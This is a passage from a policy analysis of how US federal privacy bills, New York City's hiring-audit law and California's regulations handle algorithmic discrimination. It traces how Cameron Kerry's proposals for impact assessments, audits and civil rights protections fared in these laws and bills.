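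COPRA and USCDPA both covered software that "facilitates" a human decision, which might include a spreadsheet. The report replaced "facilitates" with "significant support". It also replaced COPRA's five listed fields with a "significant effect" test, which resembles the GDPR's. Kerry and colleagues admit that this "begs the question" of what counts as significant. They propose that every company do a basic privacy risk assessment, and that a large company go on to a full study if it finds signs of significant effects. But a company could avoid the full study by underestimating the risk in its basic assessment.

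Only large data holders would have to do the full study. USCDPA, which used that category for its privacy impact assessments, set the threshold at more than 5 million people, or 100,000 for sensitive data. Kerry and colleagues thought this would cover too many companies, such as relatively small health care providers, and suggested raising the thresholds to 30 million and 3 million.

A tenant-screening firm with ordinary personal data on 6 million people would be a large data holder under USCDPA's threshold of 5 million. Under a threshold of 30 million, it would not have to assess its algorithm in advance, audit the results each year or have its chief executive certify anything, unless it also held sensitive data on 3 million people. Its scores could still determine where millions of people live. The firm would still owe the basic risk assessment and the general duties of loyalty and care.

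This fits poorly with the February brief, which treated the number of people as one factor among several. In June that number became a threshold that a company must meet before the consequences of its decisions count. It would have been closer to Kerry's own reasoning to apply the full duties to any company whose software decides on housing, jobs, credit or medical care, and to exempt very small firms. A headcount is, however, harder to dispute than a word like "significant".

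### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried disclosure and audits. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

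The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would. They checked 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, of which 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

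The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while the law covers only one, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

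The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths rule of thumb. Perhaps the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or perhaps employers with bad results did not publish them. Those employers had a reason not to publish, because the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. This is a problem for Kerry's hope that accountability records will help plaintiffs, because companies are less willing to create a document the more useful it would be in court. The June 2020 shift in the burden of proof would have had the opposite effect, by putting companies at a disadvantage if they did not know how their tools performed.

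More audits have appeared since. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 116 public audits by early November 2024, though they had considerable difficulty finding them. The quality of the audits is hard to judge, partly because the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

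Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. DCWP agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

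Kerry's proposals would avoid some of these failures. Companies would assess a tool before using it, and the FTC could demand the assessment without waiting for a complaint. But each company would still initially decide whether its system was significant enough to be covered, and New York's experience suggests that many would decide it wasn't.

### California's regulations

California has put several of these measures into privacy law, much as Kerry recommended. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations on automated decisions and risk assessments in 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses under the state's general privacy law, which covers companies with annual revenue above roughly $26 million and some smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data. The 6-million-person screening firm would be covered if it did business in California and had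 that much revenue.

The rules on automated decision-making technology cover "significant" decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must tell people before it uses the technology to make such a decision about them and, if they ask, explain how it used their data and what the outcome was. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, such as when they can appeal to a human who has the power to overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

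These rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them if someone who understands the tool's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This gives companies a reason to involve people properly, but an applicant would struggle to find out whether the reviewer did more than click "approve". A business may also withhold trade secrets from its explanation, whereas in the EU a regulator or court would decide whether it could.

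Risk assessments cover a wider range of activities, including selling personal data and processing sensitive data. Since 1 January 2026, a business has had to complete an assessment before starting any such activity, and it has until the end of 2027 to assess activities already under way. It must review each assessment at least every three years. The regulations also require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity, but not the outcomes of their automated decisions, so Kerry's fourth measure is largely missing.

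It is too early to say how well any of this works. Businesses do not have to send the agency their first summary information about risk assessments until 1 April 2028, and they have to hand over the full reports only if the agency or the state attorney general asks.

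## What later federal privacy bills took up and dropped

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) in the House in June 2022, and no general privacy bill has come closer to becoming law. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 that July, but the full House never voted on it. Section 207 of the approved version combined a ban on discrimination with duties to assess algorithms. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some recent federal bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states didn't want Congress to override their states' privacy laws.

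### Section 207

The committee's version of the House's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) forbids a company to use personal data in a way that discriminates over goods or services, or that denies people "equal enjoyment" of them, on the basis of any of six traits: sex, race, color, disability, religion and national origin.

The ban leaves out the word "unlawfully", which both COPRA and the June 2020 model bill contained. An online shop that charged women more would therefore violate the ban even if no other federal law applied, which closes one of the gaps Brody described to Congress. But a job is not obviously a good or a service, and the bill's definition of personal data excludes what an employer collects about applicants solely for hiring, so this ban, too, probably would not have covered Amazon's hiring tool.

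The tenant turned down because of her postal code would have the same trouble with the words "on the basis of" as she would under COPRA, and the bill does not shift the burden of proof to the company. The company could also point out that section 207 uses "disparate impact" in its rules on assessments but not in the ban, and a court might conclude that Congress left the term out deliberately.

The assessment duties have two levels. Within two years of enactment and every year after that, a large data holder would have to assess any algorithm that poses "a consequential risk of harm". Kerry describes a large data holder as a company with at least $250 million in revenue and data from five million people or devices. The assessment would describe the algorithm's design, training data and outputs, and the steps the company was taking to reduce harm in areas such as housing, credit and health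 care.

At the lower level, a company of any size that "knowingly develops" an algorithm for consequential decisions would have to evaluate the algorithm's design and inputs before deploying it. Companies would send both kinds of document to the FTC within 30 days and to Congress on request, but publishing a summary would be optional.

This would cover the tenant-screening firm with data on 6 million people, which the June 2020 thresholds would have exempted, but only if the firm's software was complex enough. The bill covers machine learning and techniques "of similar or greater complexity", so a simple points formula would need no evaluation, however many tenants it rejected. Kerry's original approach covered simple formulas too.

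| June 2020 recommendation | Section 207 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| FTC must refer suspected discrimination to other agencies | FTC "shall transmit" the information | Yes |
| Heavier duties for large data holders | Only they do yearly impact assessments | Yes |
| Assessment before use | Developers evaluate the design; companies that only use the algorithm do not | Partly |
| Yearly audit of results | Yearly description of outputs, with no explicit duty to measure them | Partly |
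| Algorithm duties separate from civil rights | Both in one section | No |
| Protected classes that change with federal law | Six listed traits | No |
| Company must justify differences between groups | No such rule | No |

The referral duty may be weaker than it looks. The FTC can use information it learns solely from a company's filings under section 207 only to enforce the privacy act and existing consent orders. If an assessment revealed a racial gap in a tenant score, it isn't clear that the FTC could send it to the housing department. The reason for the limit is that companies will write more candid assessments if they have less to fear from them. New York's hiring law suggests that lack of candor is a real problem.

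### Too weak or too costly

In July 2023, expecting the bill to return, Kerry praised its discrimination ban as "groundbreaking" and proposed changes to its rules on algorithms. He did not ask Congress to add the burden shift or the open-ended list of protected classes.

Kerry wanted the bill to define "consequential" by naming fields such as housing, employment and health care, and adding a general phrase about people's opportunities and their "economic, social, and personal well-being". He also thought that covering any software that "facilitates" a human decision was too broad, and preferred wording from a California bill that covered only software that is "a controlling factor".

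The second change could do harm because "controlling factor" is narrower than the "significant support" of the June 2020 report, and New York's law shows how companies can avoid a test of this kind. A landlord who looks at a score, a credit report and a reference can say that none of them controls the decision.

Kerry's other changes would make the assessments stronger. Companies that use an algorithm would have to evaluate its design, even if they bought it from someone else. Kerry thought buyers should at least have to ask about the design, though they may not be able to see inside the software. Large companies would measure outputs before and after deployment. This would largely restore the audit from his 2020 brief, though he still didn't specify a measure of fairness.

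He also wanted the bill to refer companies to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST can revise the guide faster than an agency can usually rewrite a rule, but following it would not protect a company from liability.

Finally, Kerry objected that publication was "entirely optional". He proposed that companies explain in their privacy disclosures which decisions they make with algorithms, and the data and logic behind those decisions. An applicant could then learn how a company scores people in general, but not why it rejected her.

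ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes the opposite complaint. Its *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* calls the assessments "a significant and costly undertaking" but does not estimate the cost. It also argues that existing civil rights law mostly applies online as it does in person. The objection to cost is strongest for small developers, since the design evaluation applies to them too. Kerry would have adjusted the evaluation to a company's size and complexity and to the sensitivity of its data, and the bill already let the FTC exempt low-risk algorithms from large data holders' duties. Such adjustments seem better than dropping the assessments, because without them a company may not know that its system discriminates.

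### How the civil rights sections left the privacy bill

In April 2024 Senator Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It kept a discrimination ban and algorithm assessments much like ADPPA's. It would also have let people opt out when a company used an algorithm for a consequential decision about them, such as one on housing or credit.

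A new draft in June removed these sections, which had taken up 13 of 174 pages. The deletion was apparently meant to win over House Republican leaders, but they still opposed the bill. Fifty-five organizations objected to the removal, and the committee canceled its vote later that month.

Similar language moved into a separate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in September 2024. Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a House version in December 2025. The House text, which the AI law archive AGORA lists as *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), goes well beyond ADPPA. Its protected traits include age, source of income (which would help the tenant with a housing voucher), and any other class that federal law protects.

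The bill also has a clearer test for discrimination than the June 2020 report. If an algorithm affects groups differently, the company must show that the practice is necessary for "a substantial, legitimate, and nondiscriminatory interest". Even then, the practice is illegal if an alternative could serve that interest with less difference between groups. The bill does not require the company to prove that the processing is "independent of" race, which was the hardest part of the 2020 clause to understand.

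The tenant-screening company could therefore still lose a case over using postal codes. But the bill does not specify who must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, so the tenant might need evidence about the company's software.

Before using an algorithm for a consequential purpose, a company would have to judge whether harm is plausible. If so, it would need a full evaluation, which for a developer means hiring an independent auditor. If not, it would have to file its reasons with the FTC. The June 2020 report had a similar first step but did not require a company that found no significant risk to send its finding to anyone.

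Because the bill regulates algorithms directly, it also covers uses that a consumer privacy law does not. It explicitly lists predictive policing, and it applies to companies that build such tools for governments. But this approach makes bipartisan support harder to win. All the House bill's original sponsors are Democrats, and the bill lacks the data limits and consumer rights that attracted Republicans to ADPPA.

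### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans introduced their own privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, on 21 April 2026. Summaries differ on whether it includes a rule against discrimination. ITIF says it adds no civil rights requirements, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* lists anti-discrimination protections among the bill's provisions.

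The disagreement comes from the wording of Section 3(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), which bars companies from processing personal data "in violation of a Federal law that prohibits unlawful discrimination". This forbids only what is already illegal, so a shop that charges women more would not violate it. In practice, the provision would let privacy enforcers act on violations of existing federal discrimination law.

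The bill might not cover the tenant-screening firm at all. Firms that compile reports on renters are generally consumer reporting agencies under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the bill exempts data on a person's credit or reputation that such agencies handle under that act.

People could opt out of profiling used to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a company would have to tell them beforehand that they could. But this would apply only to decisions made with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention". If a clerk glanced at each score before sending a rejection, people would probably lose the right to opt out. California's rules at least set standards for the reviewer.

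The bill does not require impact assessments, although every state with a comprehensive privacy law except Alabama, Iowa and Utah requires some form of them, according to FPF. It would also displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. A company could therefore lose its state duty to assess risks without gaining a federal one. FPF notes that displacing state laws would take lawsuits over individual laws, and that California's might partly survive because it covers data that the federal bill exempts, such as employees' data.

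At a House hearing in June, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of ADPPA, said the bill would invalidate state civil rights laws too, Roll Call reports. The preemption rule in Section 15 makes no exception for them. The short civil rights clause might even make preemption more likely, since a company could argue that a state ban on discriminatory data use "relates to" that clause. Kerry insisted in 2020 that preemption should leave civil rights laws intact.

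The hearing split largely along party lines. Republicans wanted one national standard for businesses. Gus Bilirakis, who had sponsored ADPPA and now chaired the subcommittee, complained that Americans' protection depends on which state they are in. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said companies could go on using data "however they please as long as they disclose it". She also criticized the lack of a private right of action. EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It* calls the bill worse than any privacy law the group has evaluated.

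Fitzgerald's point about disclosure matters most for Kerry's argument. ADPPA would have limited data use to what was necessary and proportionate for a product or another listed purpose. The SECURE Data Act would tie the limit to the purposes a company discloses, so a company could expand its data use by disclosing more purposes. Sensitive data would still require consent. This approach is close to the notice-and-choice model that Kerry wanted Congress to abandon. ITIF prefers the looser standard because strict limits reduce access to useful data.

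The bill is not law as of December 2026. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed the bill's April referral to committee as its last action. In late September, Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP told Quinlan that no bipartisan privacy bill had "any meaningful momentum". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Some of the same lawmakers are now addressing AI in a separate bill. The day after the hearing, Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsor of the SECURE Data Act, and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft federal framework for AI (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). For three years, it would override state laws on developing AI models, but apparently not state laws on using them (IAPP, *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on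 AI*). California's rules on automated decisions might therefore survive the AI bill but be overridden by the privacy bill. Industry, civil society and labor groups have all opposed the draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

### Did the paper influence the bills?

The evidence that the brief influenced later bills is thin. Cantwell's COPRA and Wicker's USCDPA came out before the brief, which was published in February 2020 and was partly a commentary on them. Kerry wrote in 2023 that ADPPA "built on" those two bills, and he did not claim credit for his own work.

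The June 2020 report quotes the brief and turned its ideas into legislative text, so the brief more likely influenced later bills through that report. But ADPPA left out the report's most distinctive proposals, including the burden shift and the open-ended protected classes. Most of the features that match had already appeared in earlier bills, with yearly assessments in COPRA and the large data holder category in USCDPA.

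ADPPA's referral duty is the provision most likely to have been borrowed from the June 2020 report. It uses the report's "shall transmit" instead of the weaker wording in Wicker's draft, but anyone who wanted a firmer duty would probably have made the same change. The AI Civil Rights Act also shares the phrase "substantial, legitimate, and nondiscriminatory interest" with the report, but the housing department had used nearly identical words in a 2013 rule.

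Kerry helped lead a discussion for congressional staff before the brief appeared, and he may have shaped their thinking in ways that left no trace in the bills. Only evidence from the drafting, such as a staff member's account or a credit in a committee report, could show that he did. The texts alone are equally consistent with Kerry having described and refined ideas that were already circulating in Congress.

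### The political prediction

Kerry predicted that a privacy bill could not pass unless it at least affirmed that civil rights laws apply to algorithms and included some accountability measures. Only a federal law without these provisions could prove him wrong, and no bill has passed.

ADPPA had both civil rights protections and algorithm assessments, and it won 53 of 55 votes in committee, which shows that many Republicans could accept these provisions. The bill still failed, so they were not enough to pass it. APRA is harder to interpret because removing the provisions lost it support among civil rights groups without winning over Republican leaders, whose opposition might have stopped the bill anyway. The SECURE Data Act meets half of Kerry's minimum because it affirms existing civil rights law but requires no assessment or audit of algorithms. It had no Democratic sponsors when it was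 introduced, but the missing assessments can't explain all of the Democrats' opposition, because they also object to its preemption of state law and its weak data limits.

The states offer a better test because they have passed laws. Utah's law has neither an anti-discrimination rule nor an assessment requirement, according to FPF, and Alabama's and Iowa's don't require assessments. A privacy law can therefore pass without these provisions where one party has enough votes on its own. Kerry's prediction is about Congress, where a bill usually needs support from both parties to pass the Senate. But Republican-led states such as Kentucky and Tennessee do require assessments, so Republican support for the federal bill did not depend on leaving them out.
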